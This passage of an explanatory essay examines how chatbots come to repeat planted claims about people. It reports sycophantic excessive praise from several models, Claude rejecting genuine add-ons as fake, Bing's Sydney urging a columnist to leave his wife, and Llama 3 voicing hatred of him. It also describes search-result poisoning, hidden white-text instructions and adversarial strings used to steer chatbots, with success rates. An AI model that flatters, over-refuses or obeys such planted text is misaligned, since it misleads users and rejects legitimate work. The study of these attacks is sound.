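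Of the 149 answers that used or cited planted content, 109 gave no warning. An answer can use or cite planted content without repeating its claims, so the study has no exact repeat rate. The closest figure is those 109 answers, which are 22% of all 504. The chatbots differed in how often they warned, though the numbers are small. Gemini warned in 1 of 18 cases after a neutral question, and ChatGPT in 7 of 13 after a sceptical one.

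### When the planted page is already in the results

A search-based model can use a web claim only if the search engine returns it. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removed this dependence on the search engine in a test called SearchGEO. A program between the model and the web served saved lists of ten Google results. In the attacked versions, it replaced the first result, or the first three, with fabricated ones that promoted a particular brand.

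The 44 questions asked for help with health, money, legal matters or consumer technology, and each could be answered by recommending a product or service. Each model answered every question in seven versions, one with clean search results and six with different kinds of planted results, which makes 308 cases. An attack counted as successful if another model judged that the final answer recommended the brand.

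Across 13 models, the success rate in the 264 attacked cases ran from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini was at 0.8%, and the average was 13.4%. The kind of planting made at least as much difference as the model:

| What the model found in the results | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden order to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text written as fact | 2.4% | 18.2% |
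| A misleading snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One official-looking source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three different kinds of source that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An official-looking source, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The first two rows compare hidden orders with hidden statements of fact, which Riedl's test did not do. Hidden orders like his now almost never work, and succeeded in only two of 572 attempts. But on Gemini 3 Flash, the same hidden text succeeded eight times as often when it was worded as a statement of fact. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to recognise and refuse instructions on web pages. A false statement contains no instruction to refuse, so on their account the model uses it as evidence and draws the conclusion itself.

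The last row resembles Stoner's arrangement, in which one source cited another and both came from him. It had the highest average, and on most of the models it succeeded more often than three sources that merely agreed. However, it combined an official-looking source with the chain of citations, so we can't tell how much the citations contributed.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the number or the variety of planted results matters, using only Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two different sources that agreed and 77% with three. Repeating a single official-looking source two or three times made almost no difference. With three sources, it also didn't matter whether they were at the top, middle or bottom of the list. It would be useful to repeat the test on other models, since Gemini 3 Flash was the most susceptible of the 13.

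This finding matters for ordinary people, who produce such agreement without meaning to. Orrick's festival biographies and her publisher's page all repeat what she wrote, but they are on different kinds of site under different names. If other models behave like Gemini 3 Flash, her prize will look better supported with each new festival biography. Copying the same biography to more pages of her own site should add much less support.

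Counting only outright recommendations misses some of the influence. Chen and colleagues also scored how far each answer moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1. When three sources cited one another and the attack failed, 15% of the answers had still moved by 0.3 or more compared with the clean version.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the planted results by flagging them as possibly coordinated and answering from the rest. The GPT models also resisted, but they searched little and seem to have relied on their training data. Relying on training data would not help with a person who does not appear in it.

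### Why the two rates don't compare, or carry over to people

Guerra's 31.0% and the 31.4% of Chen's most susceptible model look like the same finding. They aren't. The chance that a chatbot endorses a planted claim is a product of two things:

P(answer endorses claim) = P(page reaches the model) × P(model endorses claim | page reached it)

Chen and colleagues always gave the model the page and measured how often it endorsed the claim. Guerra and colleagues left retrieval to live search and counted any appearance of the page in an answer, even if the answer doubted it. If a chatbot wrote that one website explains why small aircraft are red but that no other source confirms it, Guerra's team would count the planting as a success, while Chen's would count it as a failure. A model that endorses nearly everything it is shown would do terribly on Chen's test, but might still be safe in practice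 from a page that no search engine ranks.

Invented figures for Orrick show why both factors matter. If search returns her page in 60% of runs and the model asserts her claim in half of those, the repeat rate is 30%. A chatbot that finds the page in every run but asserts the claim in only 30% of them has the same repeat rate but would need a quite different remedy.

Neither study asked about real people. Guerra's questions contained the planted terms, because the team was studying users who had already been told what to look up, whereas "Who is Tilda Orrick?" doesn't contain the word "prize". Chen's questions asked which product or service to use, so a planted brand had to beat established ones. Only Orrick's namesakes could compete with her in an answer about her. A person's own website is also normally a reasonable source for where she studied, while a company's website is a poor source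 for whether its product is the best.

These differences don't all affect the rate in the same direction. A question about a little-known person resembles a data void, which should raise the rate, but a chatbot may be more careful with a surprising claim about a named individual, which should lower it. I don't think anyone can estimate the rate for people from either number without running the test on people.

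A model can't tell whether a claim is true by reading the page more closely. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroundedGEO* that support is a relation between a claim and evidence outside the page. If two translators publish the same sentence about winning a prize and only one of them won it, a system that sees only the sentences can't tell which is true. Xia and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rank five products by their descriptions. Invented details that suited the shopper's query raised a product by about a third of a place on average, while matched true details gave no significant lift. A seller who invents details can fit them to the query without being limited by the facts. The lift from invented details was absent in one of the other two models they tested.

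Discounting every claim that lacks outside support could make a chatbot less likely to repeat planted claims, but it would also lead the chatbot to discount true ones. Chen and colleagues saw this in a side test about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as not genuine in 8 of 10 cases. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers in all ten clean cases but recommended a fabricated add-on in all ten attacked cases. A chatbot could similarly reject a true claim that a little-known person won a prize. When Xia and colleagues removed supporting evidence from their filter, the rate at which it wrongly pushed down honest products rose by about 31 percentage points.

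### Tests in which chatbots did better

According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots spread false information twice as often as a year earlier. Over that year, AI companies had given their chatbots web access and made them less likely to decline questions. Euronews (2025) reports that the newspaper *Les Echos* tested the French company Mistral's chatbot on false information about France, President Emmanuel Macron and Brigitte Macron. The chatbot repeated the information 58% of the time in English and 31% in French.

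NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports much better results. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and put them to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

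NPR's fairly strict standard required an answer to be right at the start, analyse the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the correct conclusion. NPR counted mixed answers as failures. The chatbots also failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results on a looser measure, which was whether an answer challenged the false story at all. The AI summaries on search pages did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half.

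Chatbots sometimes treated the same false claim very differently. One story greatly exaggerated the support for a petition against Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. ChatGPT told NPR's testers that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a separate test by NewsGuard, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed, and Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site. Some caveats also came too late to be very useful. Meta AI presented an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as the work of a real magazine, and didn't say until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

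Chatbots did much better here than with the planted pages, probably because they had better sources to find. Reporters had covered many of the underlying events, and NewsGuard had fact-checked every story, whereas nobody has fact-checked Orrick's translation prize. Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a fair point about Google's overall accuracy, but questions about a particular translator are rare too.

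Since February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, have asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing articles on them, and again afterwards. This comes closer to showing how answers change as the web changes. The reporters found 39 major errors in the first five months, but they don't say how many questions they asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

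Publishing a fact check often seemed to improve the answers. One Gemini model at first answered that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. After the fact check appeared, it cited the article and gave the correct answer. Every model that had identified a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real also corrected its answer. But two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated image of Earth as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation that it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then answered that he wasn't the mayor.

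Some of these corrections would have happened without any article. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong in 40% of runs, at random. Among the questions it got wrong the first time, it will get 60% right on the second attempt even if nothing on the web has changed. The answers that cite Full Fact's articles are better evidence, since they at least show that the chatbot found the articles. To measure the effect properly, Full Fact could delay a random half of its articles by a few days and ask the chatbot about all the claims in the meantime, though a fact-checker would have good reasons not to delay publication.

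Both companies that replied to Full Fact objected to the method. OpenAI said testing through its developer interface didn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the questions linked to social media posts instead of supplying the images. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. The fact checks were online by then, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

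### Gaps or volume

Researchers disagree about why falsehoods get into chatbots' answers. One explanation is that propagandists publish so many articles that search tools and training crawlers can't avoid them. NPR notes that at least one pro-Kremlin site has used generative AI to publish more. The other explanation is the data void, where a chatbot cites a bad page because there is no good one. Guerra and colleagues report that Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) attributed chatbots' citations of Kremlin-linked sites to data voids rather than to the volume of propaganda.

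In Guerra's own experiment, one page per topic was enough, so planting many pages isn't necessary. The researchers never tested whether several pages on one topic would have a greater effect, so they describe their result as a lower bound.

The evidence that the volume of questionable sources causes wrong answers is more mixed. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This finding doesn't separate the effect of having many questionable sources from the effect of having few reliable ones. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sites may have caused the failures, or the stories Claude failed on may have had little other coverage.

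In Chen's test, different sources added a lot, while copies of one source added almost nothing. A model sees only the results that a search returns, so a thousand copies of one article can influence it only by crowding out other pages or by looking like independent sources. The number of pages probably matters most when they seem to agree independently. The void explanation has the better support so far, at least for answers based on search. The number of pages may matter in other ways during training, which none of these experiments tested.

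An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying the numbers of false and reliable pages on the same topic. Guerra and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Topics differ so much in how easily a planted claim reaches the answer that comparing an obscure topic with a well-covered one would mostly measure differences between the topics. And the well-covered topics, such as vaccines, are the ones where adding false pages could do real harm.

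## Interviews and shared chats as sources of praise

When a podcast host publishes the transcript of an interview with Orrick, Orrick's own claims appear on the host's site. This can make more sources seem to agree, and apparent agreement between sources helped planted claims in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Readers should trust a transcript only as a record of what was said, since it can be accurate word for word and still be full of false claims. A newspaper that writes "Orrick won a prize" is responsible for that being true, whereas a transcript is accurate as long as Orrick said it. The host probably hasn't checked the claim, and the transcriber's job is to record her words without correcting them.

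### Losing the speaker, the hedge and the joke

Suppose the host asks Orrick how she came to translate sea shanties. "Well, I am the leading expert on Portuguese sea shanties," she says. "There are two of us, and the other one has retired." The host then asks about her prize, and she replies, "I think the judges liked the footnotes, but they may just have felt sorry for me." The host laughs and tells her critics must adore her.

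A few weeks later, someone asks a chatbot about Orrick. The search tool returns a few lines of the transcript, and the model turns them into a biography:

| Podcast | Chatbot's answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "I am the leading expert on Portuguese sea shanties." | "Orrick is described as the leading expert on Portuguese sea shanties." | The speaker, and the joke that followed |
| "I think the judges liked the footnotes." | "The judges praised her footnotes." | The hedge |
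| "Critics must adore you." | "Critics adore her." | The fact that the host was guessing |

The first row is the most misleading because the answer is literally true. The description of Orrick as the leading expert came from Orrick. The phrase "is described as" leaves that out, and most readers will assume somebody else said it. A fact-checker who compared the answer with the page would find that the page supports it.

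All of this can happen when the software is working normally. A snippet is short, so it can easily end before a joke's punchline. Many automatic transcripts don't label the speakers, so the model has to work out who praised whom. People shortening a text will usually cut "I think" before cutting the mention of a prize.

It is unclear how often chatbots make these changes, but there are individual examples. A writer for the Columbia Journalism Review compared the televised White House meeting at which JD Vance demanded to know whether Volodymyr Zelensky had said thank you with ChatGPT's account of the news. ChatGPT listed the components of Donald Trump's peace plan in bullet points and left out the hostility in the room.

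Other examples come from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by the chatbot Grok and launched by Elon Musk in October 2025. In Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025), a writer describes looking up their own entry, which was extremely flattering and ran to nearly 5,000 words. Of its 98 citations, 23 led to the writer's own website, compared with 3 of 29 in their Wikipedia entry. The writer attributes this to the great deal of information about them on the web, "mostly from me". Wikipedia discourages editors from relying on material that people publish about themselves, but Grokipedia used it and presented the result in an encyclopedia's tone.

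A shortage of other sources can't be the whole explanation. Stephen Harrison points out that the entry for the Wikipedia editor Steven Pruitt draws heavily on LinkedIn and Medium, even though the *Washington Post* and *Slate* are available. These are two entries in a very large encyclopedia, and the critics picked them by hand.

### The flattery loop

A shared chat is a transcript in which the second speaker is a chatbot. That creates the possibility of a loop:

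1. Orrick tells a chatbot that she is the leading expert on Portuguese sea shanties and shows it one of her translations.
2. The chatbot praises her.
3. She publishes the chat.
4. A search engine indexes the page, or a training crawler collects it.
5. A stranger asks a chatbot about Orrick, and the answer repeats the praise as independent opinion.

Orrick doesn't have to lie or even want this to happen. There is good evidence that chatbots flatter people and that search engines index shared chats, but much weaker evidence for the last step.

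### How much chatbots flatter

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, from sycophantic praise, which is exaggerated praise of the user whether or not the user is right. Either would keep the loop going, because the chatbot would repeat Orrick's boast or add a new compliment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation of a user's desired self-image. Orrick invites something close to this when she introduces herself as the leading expert.

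The most direct measurements of praise come from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*. They gave four models statements from invented users, such as a child, an engineer or a therapist. For each reply they estimated how much praise it contained and how much the statement deserved, given its quality and what one would expect of such a person:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise deserved)

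They fitted the formula to their own judgements of replies from two of the models. In one example, a therapist gives a shallow reason why being a physician is moral, and Claude calls it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally".

Asking for an opinion made excessive praise more common in all four models:

| Model | Replies with excessive praise, statement alone | Same statement followed by "What do you think?" |
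|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The subject of the conversation mattered even more. Claude praised excessively in 0.3% of its replies about chemistry and 41.9% of those about moral reasoning. Like moral reasoning, judging a translation has no answer key, so the rate in conversations about a translation's merits is probably closer to 41.9%.

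The models also adjusted their praise very little to what the user had written. GPT-5.4's users in the most deserving tenth of cases deserved almost 200 times as much praise as those in the least deserving tenth, but got about four times as much. A chatbot's compliment is therefore weak evidence that the work is good, and a later model that treats it as a review will overrate the work.

This contributes to the loop only to a limited extent, because most of the excessive praise was for what the user had written, and much less was for the user as a person. Orrick's chat is more likely to contain "this translation shows rare insight" than "you are the leading expert", and the later model would have to infer the second from the first. What counts as excessive is also a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers judged some of the same replies, and their agreement with the researchers averaged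 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

However, someone who wants a flattering chat can ask repeatedly and publish only the reply they like. Even at GPT-5.4's lower rate of 7.1%, twenty independent attempts would produce at least one excessively flattering reply about 77% of the time. Making chatbots less sycophantic would therefore do more to stop the accidental version of the loop than the deliberate one.

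### How chats get into search engines

The share button on most chatbots saves a snapshot of the conversation at its own web address. Users generally intend the link for a friend or colleague, but a search engine may find it too.

In 2025, search engines indexed shared chats from ChatGPT and then from Grok. ChatGPT users had to choose to make a shared chat discoverable, and a notice warned them that it could appear in search results. Nolan (2025) reports in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that Google had indexed over 4,500 of these chats. OpenAI then dropped the option. Morris (2025) reports in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it "a short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Grok gave users no such warning, and search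 engines indexed more than 370,000 of its chats.

Shared Claude chats also appeared on Google in 2025, and again in July 2026. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of them in 2026. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a directory of chats and that nobody can discover a link unless the user shares it. The phrase soon stopped working, but many of the links still opened. The same article puts the number of ChatGPT chats exposed on Google at almost 100,000, far above the earlier count.

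Removing a chat from Google doesn't remove every copy. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for web addresses in the format each company uses for shared chats, and collected 142,808 conversations from five chatbots, 102,740 of them from ChatGPT. They used software to remove names and other personal details before releasing the collection. A model trained on it should learn little about Orrick, but a crawler that copied the original pages would get her name along with the compliments.

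Most shared chats would not feed the loop, because people ask chatbots about their health, code and work and have little reason to type their own full name. The loop could arise by accident only if a user named someone, made a claim about that person and then shared the chat, which would be fairly unusual.

According to Nolan, marketers have discussed staging Grok conversations that mention their products, because each shared chat becomes a web page that could help a business rank higher in search results. It isn't clear that this would work, since Google might treat the pages as spam. A person could stage a conversation about their own achievements in the same way.

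### From the index to somebody else's answer

An indexed page still has to turn up in a search. Peec AI, which sells data on how AI search engines choose their sources, reports that shared Google Docs links make up 0.000217% of the addresses in its retrieval data, or about two in a million. This figure comes from a vendor, covers documents rather than chats, and averages over every kind of question. Even if shared chats are a negligible share of the web, they could matter a great deal for answers about Orrick, because a search for her name may return only six other pages.

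Chatbots cite machine-written text quite often. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) asked four chatbots with web search 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of the cited pages, and Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 3,056 of these (16%) as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

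The true share may well be higher. In trials, Pangram correctly classified all 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

The audit shows that AI-generated pages can appear in a chatbot's answers. It doesn't show how often those pages are shared chats, because Allaham and Diakopoulos counted by web domain, and the pages came from many kinds of sites, including government ones. The questions also weren't about little-known people. The researchers checked 200 of the pages that Pangram had flagged and found no statement about AI use on any of them. A shared chat looks like a chat, but if a blogger turns the same compliments into an article, a reader who clicks the link to check has no way of knowing that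 a chatbot wrote them.

Grokipedia is the closest thing to a working example. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 of its articles within days of the launch and found that the encyclopedia cites about a thousand shared Grok chats. In one of them, a private individual had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grokipedia cites this chat in its entry on him, although Grok had called some of its own material "speculative".

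Other companies' chatbots in turn use Grokipedia as a source. The *Guardian* asked ChatGPT just over a dozen questions and got nine citations of Grokipedia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. The model was GPT-5.2, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. It cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects rather than heavily covered ones, including a question about a living person, the historian Richard Evans.

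A shared chat can become a source for an encyclopedia, and the encyclopedia can become a source for a different company's chatbot. But these are separate cases, and nobody traced a single claim from a shared chat to Grokipedia and then to ChatGPT. And the best-documented chat was a search for damaging information, not praise.

### Kevin Roose and the chatbots

The most famous public transcript of a chatbot seems to have had the opposite effect on the reputation of the person talking to it. In February 2023 Kevin Roose tried the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, and at first he found it helpful for summarising news and planning holidays. Their long conversation began formally, with the chatbot introducing itself as a chat mode of Bing search. As *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* points out, the tone changed once Roose asked questions that assumed it had emotions, and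 he kept addressing it as a person. The chatbot took the name Sydney, described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, told Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Roose published the transcript, the story went viral, and Microsoft severely restricted the chatbot. Over the following months, readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots being oddly hostile about him. *AI Gossip* records two examples. Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". A version of Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs that accused him of manipulating Sydney through flattery, sympathy or threats and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". Llama 3 had no connection with Bing and came out more than a year after the conversation.

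Roose and some AI researchers theorize that articles about Sydney entered the training data of later models, which then linked his name with the end of a well-known chatbot. "In other words, they saw me as a threat," Roose wrote in a passage that Longreads reprints. The researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Roose's situation to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes its enemies.

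The theory is plausible, but screenshots can't establish it, because readers had more reason to send Roose hostile answers than dull ones. Llama 3 gave its hostile answer when asked how it felt about him. Like Roose's own questions to Sydney, that question invites the model to play a character with feelings. A proper test would ask the same question about Roose and a dozen other technology columnists, many times each, and check whether the answers about Roose were more hostile.

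The source of the later models' hostility toward Roose is also unclear. In the transcript, the chatbot says that it loves him, so models that copied its opinion would have described him fondly. *AI Gossip* argues that they weren't copying human commentators either, since "as far as we know" people had not accused him of manipulating Sydney. If so, the models derived their hostility from the story itself, and a person who publishes a chat can't count on later models to repeat its tone.

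In August 2024, Roose described his attempt to repair the damage in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* Experts had advised him to put favourable information about himself on websites that AI systems often use. He added white text, invisible to human visitors, and coded instructions to his own website to tell AI models to portray him well. He also worked with researchers who had strings of characters that look like gibberish to people but can steer a model. Harrison Dupré writes in *Shady Firms Say They’re Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things* that the researchers typed these strings into a chatbot as part of a prompt.

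The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that within days, chatbots began to praise Roose and to leave out the negative coverage unless asked about it. Roose wrote, "I can't say for certain if it was a coincidence," though the differences felt significant to him.

His doubt was justified, because he had no comparison page without the hidden text and chatbots' answers vary from run to run. The gibberish strings can't explain a general improvement, because text typed into one chat doesn't alter the answers other people get. If the website did cause the change, the timing suggests that it did so through search, as it did with Germain's hot-dog page. The repair would then have worked differently from the damage, which on Roose's theory happened in training. The models could have kept the hostile associations while also drawing on more flattering search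 results.

Roose also hid a marker claim in the white text, saying that he had received a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT mentioned the prize but described it as humorous and untrue. The hidden text had clearly reached the model, since nobody would guess such a claim. The coding scheme for Orrick's test would count this answer as "doubted", so it doesn't add to the repeat rate. The Decoder doesn't report how other chatbots responded to the marker, and suggests that a less obvious falsehood might have been accepted. An absurd marker can show whether a model has received a page's text, but it is a poor test of whether the model will repeat a false claim as fact. A more plausible marker, such as a claim about green ink, would have tested both.

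### The smallest test of the whole loop

No published study appears to have tested whether praise in an interview or shared chat carries through to a chatbot's later answers about a named person. Roose's case comes closest in some respects, but he didn't praise himself in the transcript, and there was nothing to compare the later answers with.

A small experiment could test this with one consenting person and ten pairs of harmless boasts. One of Orrick's pairs might be "I'm the leading expert on misprints in railway timetables" and "I'm the leading expert on misprints in harbour charts". She would enter each boast in a separate chat with a chatbot, add a short observation on the subject and ask for a response. She would finish all twenty chats before anyone decided which ones to publish, so any difference in flattery between the published and unpublished chats would be due to chance.

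A coin toss would then choose one chat from each pair. Orrick would post the ten chosen transcripts on separate pages of her website instead of using share links, which the company might block from search. The other ten would stay private, in an account that doesn't allow the company to train on its chats.

After a few weeks, someone else would put questions to a different chatbot from a new account. Some would ask what Orrick is known for, and others who the leading expert on each subject is. The coders would need to record whose opinion the answer presents:

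| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The answer doesn't mention the subject. |
| Credited to Orrick | "Orrick calls herself the leading expert on timetable misprints." |
| Credited to a chatbot | "In a chat on her website, an AI model praised her expertise." |
| Independent | "Orrick is regarded as the leading expert on timetable misprints." |

The loop's effect would be the share of "independent" answers for the published boasts minus the share for the private ones. The tester should also record whether each chat contained praise, whether a search engine had indexed the page, and whether the answer cited it. If the effect were zero, these records would help show whether the model missed the page or found the praise and discounted it. To test the training route as well, the tester would have to repeat the questions with search off, on a model whose training cut-off falls after publication.

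Ten pairs could show that publishing the chats affects later answers, but not whether the flattery contributes, because chatbots might be picking up Orrick's own boasts and ignoring the replies. To find out, the tester would add a third boast to each pair and publish that chat with the chatbot's replies deleted. If later answers repeated the boasts from both published versions equally often, the flattery would have made no difference, and Orrick could have got the same result by posting the boasts on her website.

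## What models store about a name

A model trained on a sentence can't always reproduce it, and even when it can, it can't always use the sentence to answer a question. A training crawler could collect every page and transcript in which Orrick talks about herself, and the next model could train on all of it and still be unable to say who she is with search switched off.

### How text changes the weights

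During training, a model processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After "Tilda Orrick won a", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable next time. Later adjustments for unrelated text can undo this change. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into a model's training text and tracked their probabilities. The model's knowledge of a fact built up through many small updates and gradually decayed unless the fact appeared again.

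In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied repetition with the kind of random draw that the test on Orrick would use. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each model, they trained a second version on the same text plus some inserted documents. These included biographies assembled at random from a database, with details such as nationality and date of birth. The draw set whether each biography was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and the biographies inserted 0 times supplied the control claims.

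The models memorised a text better the more often it appeared relative to the size of the whole training corpus. Commercial corpora are much larger than those in the experiment. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the experiment's smaller corpus contained. If the rule holds at that scale, which the experiment didn't test, a biography would have to appear 2,400 times to have the effect that 16 copies had in the smaller corpus. Larger models also tend to memorise more, so the real number may be lower.

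When a text appears in training also matters, and Orrick can't control this for her page. Wei and colleagues inserted the texts at different stages of training in six further models, and found that a model can forget a text that stops recurring.

She can't simply add copies of the same text to raise the count, either, because developers often remove duplicates before training. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that removing duplicates significantly reduces memorisation. If ten festivals paste the same biography into their programmes, the model may train on fewer than ten copies.

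A model can also learn an association that a text never states. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues found that even small models trained on chat histories indirectly reveal the speakers' personas. They then inserted dialogues under random usernames. If Orrick's shared chats are full of questions about Portuguese grammar, a model might link her name with Portuguese even if she never mentions her job.

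### Five biographies instead of one

In the best-known experiment on wording, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained very small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject, employer and city of work. The researchers then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

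Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Models trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly. Repeating a single version more often did not have the same effect, and one model trained on the same biographies 1,350 times still couldn't answer the questions.

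Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on only one wording of each biography, the classifiers could read almost nothing about the employer right after the person's name, and could identify the employer only just before it appeared in the text. The model had linked the employer to the preceding details instead of the name. For example, it associated Meta with the combination of a 2 October 1996 birth date and study at MIT. A question about the employer includes the name but not those details. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

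This is a disadvantage for Orrick, whose festival biographies and publisher's page all derive from one text she wrote. A review, an interview and a library catalogue entry that each describe her in their own words would probably help her more than another festival programme.

The 9.7% shouldn't be taken as a forecast for real chatbots, though, because these models were trained only on biographies before the questions were introduced. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with one biography each. Questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, far more than in ordinary training text. Giving varied biographies to a group of "celebrities" also improved the answers about everyone else. Real training text contains many celebrities, so varied writing about people like Einstein may improve a chatbot's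 answers about someone with only one biography.

The main finding has held up in later work. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a similar set-up, with 25 templates for each type of fact, and reports that shuffling the order of the facts and adding some variety to the wording are crucial. It also cites evidence that large models trained on real text retrieve information about a person as soon as they process the name.

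### The direction of the statement

In the experiment with one biography per person, the models answered 33% of date-of-birth questions correctly and did poorly on the other five facts. The date of birth always came first in the biography, directly after the name, so the models had nothing else to link it to. They did worst on the city of work, because the employer determined the city and the models tended to link it to the company instead of the person. So the sentence "Orrick won the prize" may link the prize to her more strongly than a paragraph about the prize's history that mentions her at the end.

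Associations in commercial models can be similarly lopsided. Li and Shi asked 36 models about software and its makers, and counted how often an answer about one mentioned the other. Every answer about Aman Sanger, a co-founder of the company behind the programming tool Cursor, mentioned Cursor, but no answer about Cursor mentioned him. The imbalance was reversed for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and his program nanoGPT. He was mentioned in 76% of the answers about nanoGPT, but nanoGPT was mentioned in 5% of the answers about him.

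This shows that a tester who asks only "Who is Tilda Orrick?" could miss an association that "Who won the translation prize in 2025?" would reveal, or vice versa. It isn't a clean test of storage, though, because a short description of a program doesn't particularly need to name its author.

### Common and uncommon names

A distinctive name helps a model recognise a person, because text about other people doesn't get mixed in. In earlier work that Li and Shi build on, common East Asian surnames roughly halved the rate at which models recognised researchers. A model that trains on pages about forty people called Wei Zhang has to separate them by context, and the pages often don't give enough of it.

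Models also split some names into more tokens than others. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example of a model representing "Emily" as one token and "Emilee" as two. They checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 models or model families, and only 23,095 were a single token in any of them. Among the more frequent names, about half of those associated with men had their own token in at least one vocabulary, compared with a quarter of those associated with women. The rate was 47% for names associated with white people and 18% for names associated with Black people. Differences remained after they adjusted for frequency and length.

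Nayeem and Rafiei compared single-token names with similar names that the models split into several tokens. They found differences in how strongly the models linked the names to words such as "excellent" and "promising" in prompts about fellowships. They didn't test recall of facts, so it's unclear whether a single-token name makes it easier for a model to store a fact such as a prize the person won. But their results show that a name can shift a model's output even when the model has stored nothing about the person.

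### Why a page can dominate a search and leave no trace

In a search for Orrick's name, a flattering page competes only with other pages that mention her, and there may be five of those. In training, a 700-token page makes up about one part in 21 billion of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and it describes her in one wording and one order.

Answering with search is also much easier for the model, because it only has to copy the prize from the page. Without search, the model must have linked the prize to her name months earlier, in a form that the question can trigger, and kept that link through all the training that followed.

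### NameRank

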